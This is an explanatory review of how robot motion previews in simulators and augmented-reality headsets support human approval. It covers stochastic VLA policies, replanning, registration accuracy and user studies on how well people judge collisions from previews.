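# Previewing Robot Motion for Human Approval in Simulation and Augmented Reality

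## Approving a motion and the ways execution can differ from it

A motion preview shows a person where a robot is about to go. It can be a line drawn over the real workspace in a headset, a rehearsal in a simulator, or a short video from a learned model. The approver is the person who looks at the preview and then accepts, rejects or interrupts the motion. *Augmented Reality and Robotics* (Suzuki, Karim and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 460 papers, traces the use of augmented reality for simulating programmed robot behaviour back to the early 1990s.

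A programmed behaviour stays the same while someone inspects it, but many robots now run on learned programs whose output is partly random and which recompute the motion while the robot is moving. The robot can therefore execute a different motion from the one the person approved. How much a preview helps depends on what causes the difference.

Suppose someone types an instruction for a robot arm to move a cup from a kitchen counter to the sink, beside a glass that is already there. When the software asks for confirmation and the person clicks yes, they have agreed to the end state but to very little else.

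### What the instruction leaves open

Several different motions fit the instruction, and some of them break the glass. The arm can pass to the left of the glass, to the right of it or over it. It can lower the cup gently or let go too early. It can also grasp the cup from above or from the side, which *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of different strategies that are valid for the same camera image.

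The approver would need to see a trajectory, which is the robot's position as a function of time. Lynch and Park (2017), in *Trajectory Generation*, split it into two parts. The path $\theta(s)$ is the sequence of positions the arm passes through as $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and the time scaling $s(t)$ sets when the arm reaches each of them. Together they give the trajectory $\theta(s(t))$, with velocity $\theta'(s)\,\dot{s}$. If the arm follows the same path in half the time, its velocity doubles at every point and its acceleration quadruples. A preview that shows only a line in the air omits timing, velocity and acceleration, which matter if the robot is carrying a full cup.

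People can enter a command and get a motion they did not intend, and in aviation this has been fatal. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to set a glide path of 3.0 degrees. Because the autopilot was in a different mode, the same entry produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

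The kitchen robot runs a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into motion commands. The policy determines whatever the instruction leaves open. A policy built on a pretrained model of images and language is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A deterministic policy always gives the same commands for the same inputs, while a stochastic policy draws its commands from a probability distribution, so the same cup, sink and instruction can lead to different motions.

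The randomness is there for a good reason. People who demonstrate the task will sometimes go left of the glass and sometimes right. As Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, policies that output a single answer tend to average such demonstrations. The average of the left and right routes passes through the glass. Many recent VLAs therefore start from a vector of random noise and transform it step by step into a motion, so that different noise can yield either route. When Yao and colleagues ran one such policy repeatedly on the same scene with the same instruction, some runs succeeded and others failed. Each run of a policy from a starting state is called a rollout, whether it happens on the real robot, in a simulator or inside a learned model.

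A policy of this kind also plans the trip to the sink one action chunk, or short sequence of future commands, at a time. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and the policy then replaces the rest with a new prediction from fresh observations, which is called replanning. *PrT-Flow* (2026) takes this scheme as its standard case. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, the policy predicted 50 actions and the robot executed 10, so the other 40 never ran as predicted. Each chunk also changes what the cameras see next, so small initial differences can build up into quite different trajectories, according to Yao and colleagues. A preview of the whole trip therefore shows only one of many possible rollouts.

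### Consent before motion and consent by silence

People can approve a robot's motion under two arrangements, which correspond to levels 5 and 6 of Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter on air traffic control, reprints the scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion, after which the computer goes ahead even if the human hasn't responded.

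A few recent manipulation systems work like level 5, except that a model approves the motion instead of a person. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from StellarEdge AI, describes software through which a general-purpose model controls two simulated arms. The simulation pauses, and the arms don't move until the model has inspected a preview of the complete motion with its path and clearance warnings. In *VPTwin* (2026), a planner divides the task into six stages. The algorithm accepts a plan and sends it to the hardware only if every stage passes both a simulation check and a check on predicted video. *VPTwin* compares this planner with π0.5, a widely used VLA that has no acceptance step, so anyone who wants one has to build it around the policy.

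*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the other arrangement, in which the robot keeps moving unless someone interrupts. The operator wears a headset that draws the policy's predicted motion in the workspace. The policy predicts 30 steps at a time, and the robot runs 10 before a new prediction replaces the rest. There is no accept button. If the predicted motion looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and steers the arm by hand while the policy keeps producing predictions. The operator lets go once a prediction looks acceptable, and the researchers count the prediction shown at that moment as accepted. This is about as explicit as approval gets in this arrangement, and the robot still follows the accepted prediction for at most 10 steps.

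Silence is weak evidence of agreement, because an approver who does nothing may have misread the motion, looked away, or not finished thinking. Olson's review found that when pilots went from flying aircraft to supervising automation, they took wrong control actions less often but failed to intervene more often. People are relatively poor monitors, and pilots in automated cockpits tend to check particular instruments for what they expect, so they miss what they do not expect. Similarly, an approver watching whether the cup reaches the sink could easily miss the arm's elbow swinging towards the glass. Boredom probably matters less in the kitchen, since a trip to the sink lasts seconds and a flight lasts hours, but approvers could well share the pilots' habit of checking only for the expected outcome.

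Interrupting is also hard to time. Writing about air traffic management in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) observe that a late intervention means taking over a situation that may already be getting worse. Software that flags exceptions does not remove the problem, because designers typically set it to flag them too early or too late.

Asking for approval before the robot moves keeps the arm at rest while the approver thinks, but it does not ensure that the approval is informed. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems: When and why it breaks down*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each to study how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affect decisions about actions that the automation proposes. The subtitle presupposes that consent sometimes fails. A robot that waited for approval before every chunk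 would also halt every few steps, so in practice the approver has to approve a longer motion, and someone then has to make sure the robot follows it.

### What "intent" covers

Researchers usually call what a preview conveys "robot motion intent". In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) found that the term lacked a clear definition and tried to define it through a scoping review, a survey that maps what a field has studied. They extracted 172 separate intents from 77 papers.

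Just over half of these (93) concern motion itself, meaning where the robot will go or which object it will handle. Another 39 concern state, such as a light for "moving" or an outline around the objects the robot has detected. Of the rest, 27 are instructions to the human and 13 are bids for attention. In the kitchen, the four kinds would be a line from the cup to the sink, an outline around the glass, a request to move the glass aside, and a beep before the arm starts. The outline may be as useful to an approver as the line, because the line alone doesn't show whether the software detected the glass or the path clears it by luck.

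The review also sorts the people involved into collaborators, observers, coworkers and bystanders. More than half of the intents (94) go to observers, who supervise the robot and must be ready to take over, as in the interruption arrangement. None of the four definitions describes a person who must accept the motion before it starts. The review also covers 53 papers on mobile robots, which drive or fly, and only 13 on robotic arms, so findings about arrows on a corridor floor may not apply to an arm reaching past a glass.

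The word "intent" can also mislead, because a stochastic policy has no settled motion beyond its current chunk, only a range of possible continuations. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions (2026)* deals with VLAs in which one part plans waypoints, intermediate positions for the arm, and another part generates the movements between them. A waypoint may have almost no effect on what the arm does. To test this, one can change a waypoint and compare the resulting change in the action with the change from redrawing the noise. If the two are about the same size, the waypoint has little influence on the action, and a display of it would accurately show a plan that the robot does not follow.

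### Three errors between belief and motion

Approving and executing a motion involves four trajectories, which can differ. The approver believes the preview showed $b$, the preview actually showed $p$, the software then commands $c$, and the robot performs $a$.

The difference between $b$ and $p$ is reading error: the approver sees the line pass well to the left of the glass when it really passes just in front of it. Between $p$ and $c$ lies substitution error, which comes from a new random draw or from replanning: the preview went left, and the next chunk goes right. Between $c$ and $a$ lies physical error, from imperfect tracking, contact, slip or objects that have moved: the command was fine and the cup slid in the gripper. For any distance $d$ between trajectories, the triangle inequality gives

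$$d(b,a) \le d(b,p) + d(p,c) + d(c,a).$$

The total gap is at most the sum of the three errors, and it can be smaller because errors sometimes cancel. For example, if an approver perceives the path as two centimetres too far left and the arm then drifts two centimetres left, the arm moves where the approver expected.

Let $d$ be the largest distance, at any moment, between a point on the arm or the cup in one trajectory and the same point in the other. Suppose the approver believes that everything stays at least six centimetres from the glass, and the three errors add up to no more than four. The real motion then clears the glass by at least two centimetres, provided that the approver is right about where the glass is and nobody moves it. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the total gap. If the preview and the command are 30 centimetres apart at some point, on opposite sides of the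 glass, while reading error is two centimetres and physical error is one, the total gap is at least 27 centimetres, and a sharper display would barely change that.

The choice of distance measure also matters. A measure that compares only paths gives a distance of zero between a slow motion and a violent one that follow the same line. Dynamic time warping, which is often used to compare recordings that run at different speeds, does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the bound does not hold for it.

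Different kinds of preview reduce different parts of the sum. Drawing the path in the real workspace mainly reduces reading error, because the approver no longer has to transfer a picture from a screen to the counter. Legible motion, which lets an onlooker infer the goal early from the movement, also helps with reading. Presentation matters even when all the information is there. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to spot an error still missed it because the layout was so poor. A simulator or a predicted video can reduce physical error if it reproduces contact well enough for the approver to reject a command that would end in a slip. Accuracy alone does not let any of these displays reduce substitution error, because something also has to tie the robot to the displayed motion.

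A classical planner makes it easy to send the controller the same motion that the person approved. LaValle's textbook page *Trajectory planning* describes the usual method, in which the planner first computes a collision-free path and then assigns velocities along it. The result is stored as one object, which the approver views and the controller receives, so substitution error is close to zero. This depends on storing the result, because many such planners use random sampling and could return a different route if they ran again after approval.

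When a policy samples and replans, the person usually clicks to approve one prediction before the policy makes the next. The next prediction starts from new noise and new camera images, so it can differ from the one approved. Fixing the noise would remove only the first source of difference. The change from one predicted chunk of actions to the next can be measured in the robot's motion. In simulated tabletop tasks, Zhan and colleagues found that the motion of π0.5 was about twice as jerky at the boundaries between chunks as inside them.

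Even without substitution error, physical execution can differ from the approved motion. The *Auriga Technical Report* gives success rates from 210 simulated episodes. When the model could move objects directly along its chosen waypoints, without an arm, it succeeded in 76.2% of them. When it had to drive the arm through the benchmark's standard interface, it succeeded in 22.5%, with grasps that missed by a few millimetres, objects dropped on the way and collisions with container rims. Auriga, which executes the previewed motion and stops when a stage misses its tolerance, reached 59.2%. These results suggest that choosing the right object and destination is often easier than physically carrying out the move. However, they do not isolate physical error, because the standard interface also lacks a preview of the full route and the model ran there with less reasoning effort.

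Replanning is also one of the main defences against physical error. If someone nudges the glass after the approver accepts the motion, a robot following a stored trajectory may hit it. A policy that works from new images might steer around the glass, but it would then follow a path that nobody approved.

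## Drawing a planned motion in the real workspace

A classical planner computes the whole motion before the robot moves, so a preview can show all of it. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) built such a preview system for Baxter, a two-armed robot, and described it in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*. The system uses the Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that adds graphics to the wearer's view of the room.

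The user drags a virtual gripper to where the real one should end up and says "plan". Planning software called MoveIt computes a motion from the arm's current position, and the headset draws it over the real robot and table. If the user says "move", the robot carries out the motion. Otherwise the user can shift the goal or ask for another plan. The planner searches at random, so a second request will almost certainly return a different route.

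### From joint angles to a picture

MoveIt returns a list of joint angles, each with a time stamp. Before the headset can draw anything, software has to work out where those angles put each part of the arm, a calculation called forward kinematics. For an arm with two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ that moves in a flat plane, with shoulder angle $\theta_1$ and elbow angle $\theta_2$, the gripper is at

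$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2).$$

The first term of each sum gives the position of the elbow. Real arms have more joints and move in three dimensions, but the principle is the same.

When joints turn at steady rates, the gripper usually follows a curve. For example, when a straight arm measuring 80 cm from shoulder to gripper turns 90 degrees at the shoulder, the gripper moves along an arc. A straight line drawn between its start and end points would be 23 cm away from that arc in the middle.

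Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) encountered a milder version of this problem in *EVE*, an iPad app in which people guide a virtual robot arm around their table to record demonstrations for training a real one. The first version drew a straight line from the gripper to the user's hand. Three of the ten people who tried it said the line helped them understand the motion, but three others said it did not show clearly how the robot would move. The researchers then changed the app to draw the gripper's exact curved path.

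Some learned policies don't output joint angles. The ones that Jiang and colleagues displayed output the gripper's position and orientation, which software can draw directly, but these don't determine where the elbow goes. The Franka arm in their display has seven joints, one more than it needs to place and orient a gripper, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. To draw where the elbow will go, the preview would have to run the same calculation as the robot's controller in advance.

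### Lining up the graphics with the robot

Forward kinematics gives positions relative to the robot's base, while the headset places graphics relative to its own map of the room. Registration finds the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that convert one into the other:

$$p_{\text{headset}} = R\,p_{\text{robot}} + t.$$

The same $R$ and $t$ apply to every point, so a mistake in either displaces the whole preview. The approver then sees the trajectory in the wrong place, even if the headset received the right one. Looking carefully doesn't reduce this displacement, which adds to any error the approver makes in reading the preview.

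In Rosen and colleagues' system, the user registered the graphics by hand when the app started, moving a life-size virtual Baxter until it lined up with the real one. The researchers considered QR codes but chose the manual method because of problems with the headset's tracking. Some participants still noticed imperfect alignment, and the researchers saw the graphics drift by several centimetres over long use. Schreiter, Tan and colleagues later used manual registration with a HoloLens 2 in *Exploring Augmented Reality Visualizations for Communicating Robot Intent in Robotic Ultrasound*, and they list possible misalignment among the limitations.

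Jiang and colleagues register their headset with a QR code. In systems that use printed markers, a camera on the headset sees the marker, and software works out the marker's position and orientation from how its known pattern appears in the image. Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues (2026), in *SurgNavAR*, write this kind of calculation as a chain of transformations. For a robot the chain is

$$T^{\text{headset}}_{\text{robot}} = T^{\text{headset}}_{\text{camera}}\;T^{\text{camera}}_{\text{marker}}\;T^{\text{marker}}_{\text{robot}},$$

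and each link can add error. The last one, the offset between the marker and the robot, is easy to overlook because the headset never measures it. In *ETHOS* (2025), a system that pairs a physical robot with virtual reality, the researchers calibrated this offset with motion-capture equipment.

Surgical systems give an idea of how accurate marker-based registration can be. Thabit and colleagues report a registration accuracy of about 3 mm on two headsets. In *All-in-One Augmented Reality Guided Head and Neck Tumor Resection* (2026), marker-based registration with a HoloLens 2 had a median error of 1.7 mm and a maximum below 4 mm. Errors would probably be larger for a kitchen robot, because a surgeon works in a small area, while a robot arm may reach a metre or more from the marker.

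An error in the marker's estimated orientation shifts points more the farther they are from the marker. If the software gets the orientation wrong by a small angle $\varphi$, in radians, a point at distance $r$ from the marker can shift by about $r\varphi$. An error of one degree (0.0175 radians) can shift a point by about 3.5 mm at 20 cm, 1.4 cm at 80 cm and 3.5 cm at 2 m.

The Robotiq 2F-85, a common industrial gripper, opens to 85 mm, which leaves 7.5 mm on each side when it grasps a cup 70 mm wide. If the graphics were 3.5 cm out of place, the approver could mistake a good grasp for a collision with the cup, or the reverse. To keep the shift below 7.5 mm at a distance of 2 m, the software would have to get the angle right to within about 0.2 degrees. The same 3.5 cm shift would take up more than half of the 6 cm clearance the approver expected when the arm passed the glass.

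*RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) reduces angular error by placing a QR code at each corner of the table and refining the orientation with a plane fitted to depth measurements of the surface. Spacing the codes widely should help because the same depth error then causes a smaller error in tilt. A 2 mm error in the depth of one edge of a 10 cm code shifts the estimated tilt by more than a degree, while the same error between codes a metre apart shifts it by about 0.1 degrees.

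A marker can stop drift only if the headset reads it repeatedly. Thabit and colleagues' software updates a marker's position while the camera can see the marker, and otherwise relies on the headset's own tracking. In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), the user marks the robot's base once, and the headset reloads that mark whenever it starts in the same room.

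An approver can check for drift if the headset also draws the robot's current position. The display by Jiang and colleagues includes a virtual arm that copies the real arm's posture. A visible offset between the two would be a reason not to trust the path. The offset is easiest to see at the gripper, because an angular error barely shows at the base.

### What each form of preview leaves out

Once the graphics are in the right place, the designer still has to choose which parts of the motion to draw.

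| Form | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target marker | The object or place the robot is heading for | The route, elbow and timing |
| Gripper line | The route of the gripper | The elbow, timing, speed and grip |
| Series of ghost arms | The whole arm at selected moments | The positions in between and the speed |
| Animated replica | The whole arm, with timing and grip if it plays at true speed | Every moment except the current one |
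| Swept volume | All the space the arm will pass through | The order, direction, speed and grip |
| Floor path | The route of a robot that drives or walks | Height and any movement of an arm |

Rosen and colleagues began with an animation, which took the least computation to draw because only one virtual arm appears at a time, but users had to watch the loop several times to inspect the whole motion. A continuous trail of arms would have been cluttered and slow to draw, and a line tracing only the gripper's path would not have shown collisions further up the arm. They settled on a series of ghost arms that darken along the route to show direction. They also simplified the arm models, because heavy graphics slow the HoloLens's tracking as well as its display, so extra detail could have made the alignment worse.

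Newer headsets have eased that limit. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that plays an animated replica on a Meta Quest 3. The tool averaged about 110 frames per second while requesting and previewing plans, on a display that refreshes 120 times a second. After inspecting the animation, the user presses "Execute Trajectory" to send the plan to the robot. Faster hardware doesn't shorten the animation, though, and an approver who looks away while it plays still misses part of the motion.

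Ghost arms leave gaps along the path. If they are 10 cm apart, a glass 7 cm wide fits between two of them, and the preview looks safe even though the arm will hit the glass. A swept volume fills the gaps but doesn't show when the arm will be in each place. It works for a glass that stays put, but it marks too much space as occupied for a person who wants to reach across the counter after the arm has passed.

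A gripper line can show more than the gripper's path. Jiang and colleagues draw two trails, one for each fingertip. The distance between them shows whether the gripper is open, their arrangement shows how it is turned, and the colours darken towards later actions. Each pair of points stands for one action, and the robot runs 20 actions a second, so the spacing along a trail also shows speed. Successive points one centimetre apart mean the fingertip moves at 20 cm per second. The preview covers only a second and a half and doesn't show where the elbow will go.

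Drawing the whole arm can reveal limits that a line tracing the gripper's path does not show. In the experiment by Avdiu and colleagues, five people moved a box with a handheld gripper to record demonstrations for a robot. Without graphics, 16 of 50 recordings required the robot to turn a joint past its limit. When a headset drew the arm that would have to follow the gripper, 3 of 50 did. The headset also helped people start from a consistent position, which may explain part of the improvement.

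Target markers show the least of a planned motion, and this seems to affect how people respond to them. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people steer a robot arm together with software that guessed which object they wanted. One group saw no graphics, another saw a sphere around the guessed object, and a third saw the sphere and ghost grippers along the route. Only the third group left the controls alone for a significantly larger share of the motion than the group without graphics. This is evidence that they were more willing to hand over control, which people may also do when the robot is about to make a mistake.

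Preferences are an equally uncertain guide. The six people who tested the designs by Schreiter and colleagues liked arrows best because they made the direction clear, and complained that virtual copies of the tool and continuous ribbons hid the scene. *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance* (Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li, 2023) reports a larger test, in which 18 people watched a remote arm through a camera. When the robot planned the whole motion and they only supervised, 16 wanted to see its path, but 15 chose no obstacle markings because they expected the robot to avoid obstacles on its own. Without those markings, an approver could miss that the robot has not detected the glass.

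### Depth, collisions and field of view

A virtual arm passes through real objects. Half of the ten people in the first EVE trial complained that the app did not detect collisions. When Wang and colleagues later compared EVE with an older app, AR2-D2, many people failed a food-sorting task in AR2-D2 because they assumed that the virtual robot would steer around obstacles. Checking for collisions automatically would have needed a depth map of the scene, which was too demanding for the iPad, so the researchers added a replay with a partly transparent arm to let users look for collisions themselves.

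ERUPT uses MoveIt to plan motions around the objects in a model of the scene. The user can add simple shapes to this model by hand or import the headset's scan of the furniture. MoveIt cannot account for a glass that is missing from the model, so the approver still has to compare the preview with the real counter.

That comparison requires users to judge depth, and four of the ten EVE users had trouble judging positions in three dimensions on the flat screen. Wang and colleagues responded by drawing the gripper's shadow on the table as a green line of matching size, which shows what the gripper is above. Four people also said the life-size virtual arm hid the objects they were working with. The app could already replace the arm with a small cylinder, green for an open gripper and red for a closed one. The final version also let users move the iPad to look from other angles.

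Headsets help users judge depth by showing each eye its own image, but software that doesn't know the shape of the real objects draws all graphics in front of them. A path that runs behind a drinking glass then appears to run in front of it. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) adds an invisible model of the robot's head that hides any graphics behind the real head. *ARMimic* (2025) uses depth maps to keep a virtual robot from covering the user's arm. Depth maps are less reliable for a drinking glass because depth cameras often measure what is behind the glass instead.

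Correct occlusion also hides the part of the path behind an obstacle, which may be the part the approver most needs to check. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, deliberately kept a red sphere above a walking robot visible through obstacles. Their headset also drew arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 metres of the robot's route. When the robot was outside the display, an icon at the edge pointed towards it.

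A narrow display can also cut off part of an arm's planned path. At a distance of one metre, a display 30 degrees wide covers only 54 cm, so a one-metre path from the cup to the sink doesn't fit. The approver has to turn their head or step back to see the rest, and may approve the motion without ever seeing all of it at once.

### Headset, tablet, projector or monitor

A headset leaves the hands free and shows the path from the wearer's viewpoint. The wearer can walk around to inspect it, which about a third of participants in the study by Rosen and colleagues said they liked. In *Augmented Workspace for Human-in-the-Loop Plan Execution*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues considered the HoloLens too heavy and its limits on side vision too severe for long sessions, though they expected later models to improve. A tablet is cheaper and more familiar, but it occupies a hand and shows the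 scene from the camera's position instead of the user's.

Projectors don't require people to wear anything, and Suzuki and colleagues note that they make it easy for several people to share a display. However, Rosen and colleagues list as a drawback that a projector can give only a few people graphics with the correct perspective. Whether this matters depends on the graphic. An arrow lying flat on the counter is in the right place for everyone, but a path meant to float above the counter looks right from only one position. Projectors are therefore better for showing floor routes and danger zones than for showing an arm lifting a cup over a glass. They also need controlled lighting, and the arm can block the beam.

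A monitor can show the plan from any angle and is the natural choice when the robot is in another building, but someone standing beside the robot has to look away from the arm to use it. Many participants in the study by Rosen and colleagues found moving the viewpoint with a mouse cumbersome, and they judged collisions more slowly and less accurately with the monitor than with the headset.

An approver who is looking at the workspace can still miss important things in it. Qu and colleagues gave 30 people the same information on either a headset or a phone. Those with the headset perceived the robot better but were no more aware of their surroundings. Eye tracking showed that the attention they no longer gave to a map went to the graphics instead of the room. An approver in the kitchen could follow the line to the sink and not notice that someone has moved the glass.

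## How accurately people judge a previewed motion

Rosen and colleagues tested their ghost-arm display by asking 32 people whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions without being told that half ended in a collision. The researchers arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any single viewpoint.

Participants judged the motions under three conditions. In the first, the headset drew ghost arms over the real table. In the second, a monitor showed the same ghost arms in a 3D scene, with the blocks captured by a depth camera. In the third, the real arm moved without a preview, and participants pressed a stop button if they thought it would hit something.

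| | Headset | Monitor | Stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average judging time | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |
| Felt able to predict collisions (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or when watching the arm, but they still misjudged about one motion in four. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. People were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than when watching the arm.

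Participants decided 7.44 seconds faster with the headset than with the monitor. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of this study, reported this as a 62% reduction, but it had divided the difference by the headset time. The 2019 journal version corrected the figure to 38%, the reduction relative to the monitor time.

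The stop-button trials always came first, so participants had seen the arm attempt all 14 motions before they used either display. Practice could explain part of the displays' advantage over the stop button. It is less likely to explain the headset's advantage over the monitor, because half the participants used the headset first and half the monitor.

The motions were recordings, and the real arm never moved in the two preview conditions, so substitution error and physical error did not affect the results. The experiment measured reading error, along with any misalignment of the graphics. It did not test whether a robot would have followed the preview.

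### Missed collisions and false alarms

Accuracy depends partly on how well a person can tell colliding motions from safe ones, and partly on how readily they answer "collision". Someone who rejects every motion catches every collision but still scores only 0.50. Signal detection theory separates ability from readiness. Let $H$ be the hit rate, the share of colliding motions that a person calls colliding, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of safe motions that they call colliding. Sensitivity is then

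$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A person who cannot tell the two kinds of motion apart has $H = F$ and a $d'$ of zero, however cautious they are.

Under this model, someone using the headset, with a $d'$ of 1.79, who makes both mistakes equally often would accept 19% of the colliding motions and reject 19% of the safe ones. A more cautious person with the same $d'$ could accept only 5% of the colliding motions, but would reject 44% of the safe ones. Keeping to the same 5% would mean rejecting 76% of the safe motions with the monitor, where $d'$ is 0.94, and 80% with the stop button, where it is 0.82.

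Rosen and colleagues treated false alarms as the more serious mistake because they slow the work down, and did not penalise wrong answers. An approver in the kitchen would usually worry more about false acceptances, where someone approves a motion that should have been rejected. The researchers report accuracy and $d'$ but not the share of colliding motions that people approved. An accuracy of 0.76 means about 3.4 mistakes in 14 motions. If all of them were false acceptances, people approved nearly half of the seven colliding motions.

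### Acting on a preview

Gruenefeld, Prädel and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the ARm*, studied people working next to a robot arm rather than judging its motions one at a time from a safe distance. Participants did a small mental task in the shared workspace while a headset showed them the gripper's path, a virtual copy of the arm or a cylindrical volume. The aim was for people to get out of the way in time, because industrial robots often shut down when their sensors detect a collision.

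With the volume, people needed the least head movement and felt safest. They also let the arm come closer before they left the workspace, without causing shutdowns. According to Schreiter and colleagues' summary of this experiment, people also anticipated the robot's next movement most accurately with the volume.

A volume suits the decision these people faced, which was whether to move out of the way. It may not suit judging whether a cup will clear a glass, because that can depend on how the gripper holds the cup. Also, letting the arm come closer is a benefit only while the robot stays inside the volume. If a policy replanned and the robot left the volume, people who trusted the display would have less time to react.

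*Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a preview helps people deal with a robot that has located an object incorrectly. Sixteen people handed an 8 cm cube to a robot arm. In half the conditions, the headset drew an outline where the robot's software had located the cube and a ghost gripper where the robot was going to grasp it. The researchers also added an error, averaging 10 cm, to the cube's estimated position in half the conditions, and participants had to move the cube into the gripper's path.

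| Failed handovers | Without graphics | With graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate position | 4 | 4 |
| Added error | 10 | 4 |

Each cell counts the failures on the way to 48 successful handovers, so with the added error, the failure rate was about 17% without graphics and 8% with them. The counts are small and the researchers give no significance test, but their observations are consistent with this difference. People moved the cube to the grasp point quickly and then held still when they had the graphics, but kept adjusting as the arm approached when they didn't.

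The graphics did not help when the position was accurate, probably because there was little to correct. They could help when there was an error because the software chose the grasp at the start of the handover and kept it, so the robot went where the ghost gripper was. If the robot had chosen a new grasp halfway, people would have been holding the cube in the wrong place.

### Predicting what the robot does next

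An approver has to understand and predict the robot's motion as well as know its current position. Researchers can test this by pausing a task, blanking the display and asking people questions about perception (where is the robot?), comprehension (is it getting closer?) and projection (where will it go next?).

Qu and colleagues used this method to compare a headset with a phone. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the walking robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. The headset gave no reliable advantage on comprehension or projection, even though its arrows showed the robot's upcoming route. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings, which included a remote-control car and an overhead obstacle.

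Both groups could see the planned route, so the result is about how to present a preview, not whether to have one. For some questions, participants had to say which part of the room the robot would visit next, and the arrows may not have extended that far. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, a phone-based study from Bowling Green State University and NYU Tandon, reports more favourable results. Its 58 participants viewed scenes in which an app drew a mobile robot's destination, its route, or a virtual copy of the robot with a safety zone around it. They answered questions about the robot's goal, obstacles and where a person could safely stand, and scored 86.5% on average.

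It is hard to tell how much the app contributed to that score. NYU Tandon says that people became significantly better at anticipating the robot, but mentions no group that answered the questions without the graphics. Some answers may have been obvious from the scene alone. The score also can't be compared with the 0.76 in the collision study, because the questions differed and guessing may have been easier or harder.

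### Confidence, trust and perceived safety

More than 96% of participants in the phone study said the app improved their understanding of the robot's intentions and their confidence in predicting its behaviour. This finding is useful if the aim is to make people comfortable around robots, but it does not show that their predictions became more accurate. Several of the other experiments give reasons to distinguish confidence from accuracy.

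In the collision study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. They felt most able to predict collisions when using the headset, and they were also most accurate with it, though they still misjudged about a quarter of the motions. The questionnaire asked only for an overall impression, so it cannot show whether people felt less sure about the motions they misjudged. This matters because an approver who is equally sure of every judgement will not know when to ask for another view.

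Newbury and colleagues found a clearer gap. On a five-point scale, the graphics raised average trust from 3.06 to 3.94, predictability from 3.59 to 4.50 and perceived safety from 3.78 to 4.31. These averages cover trials with and without the added error, but the graphics reduced failures only in the trials with the error.

Perceived safety also barely changed with the error itself. It averaged 4.06 when the robot had the right position and 4.03 when it was about 10 cm off. People may have been right to feel safe, because the arm slowed sharply over the last 7 cm. But their safety ratings can't be used to detect that the robot is reaching for the wrong place.

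In the study by Qu and colleagues, headset users agreed less than phone users that the interface drew their attention away from their surroundings (3.6 against 4.33 out of 5). Yet eye tracking showed that both groups spent about the same share of fixation time on the physical room, 29.8% with the headset and 29.4% with the phone. Headset users spent another 28.3% on the graphics drawn over the room, which probably felt like looking at the room.

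Ratings of the same design can conflict. The six people who tried the designs by Schreiter and colleagues found spheres the easiest way to understand the robot's upcoming positions (4.67 out of 5), but felt least safe with them (2.50). Wang and colleagues expected a display without the arm's joints to score worst for conveying motion, but it did not. They suggest that users could easily guess how the joints were moving because the virtual arm moved in nearly straight lines. With less regular motion, users could still feel informed about the elbow's movement even though the display doesn't show it.

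Researchers sometimes choose perceived safety as the main outcome. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), for example, set out to test whether drawing a mobile robot and its planned motion lowers the perceived risk of collision. Lower perceived risk is desirable if the robot is safe, but it leads to false acceptance if the motion is bad.

### False acceptance and overtrust

In *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, Gad (2024) tested whether four participants could tell when a virtual robot's rehearsal had failed. The robot rehearsed stacking a red cube on a blue one, with a written list of the steps beside it. Three of the ten rehearsals succeeded, and seven contained staged failures, such as a gripper that opened too early. The participants identified 97% of the failures.

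The hardest failure to spot ended with the blue cube on the red one. The robot appeared to do the task correctly, and participants saw the mistake only when they replayed the steps and compared them with the written plan. In the kitchen, people could similarly miss a mistake along the way if the preview ends with the cup in the sink.

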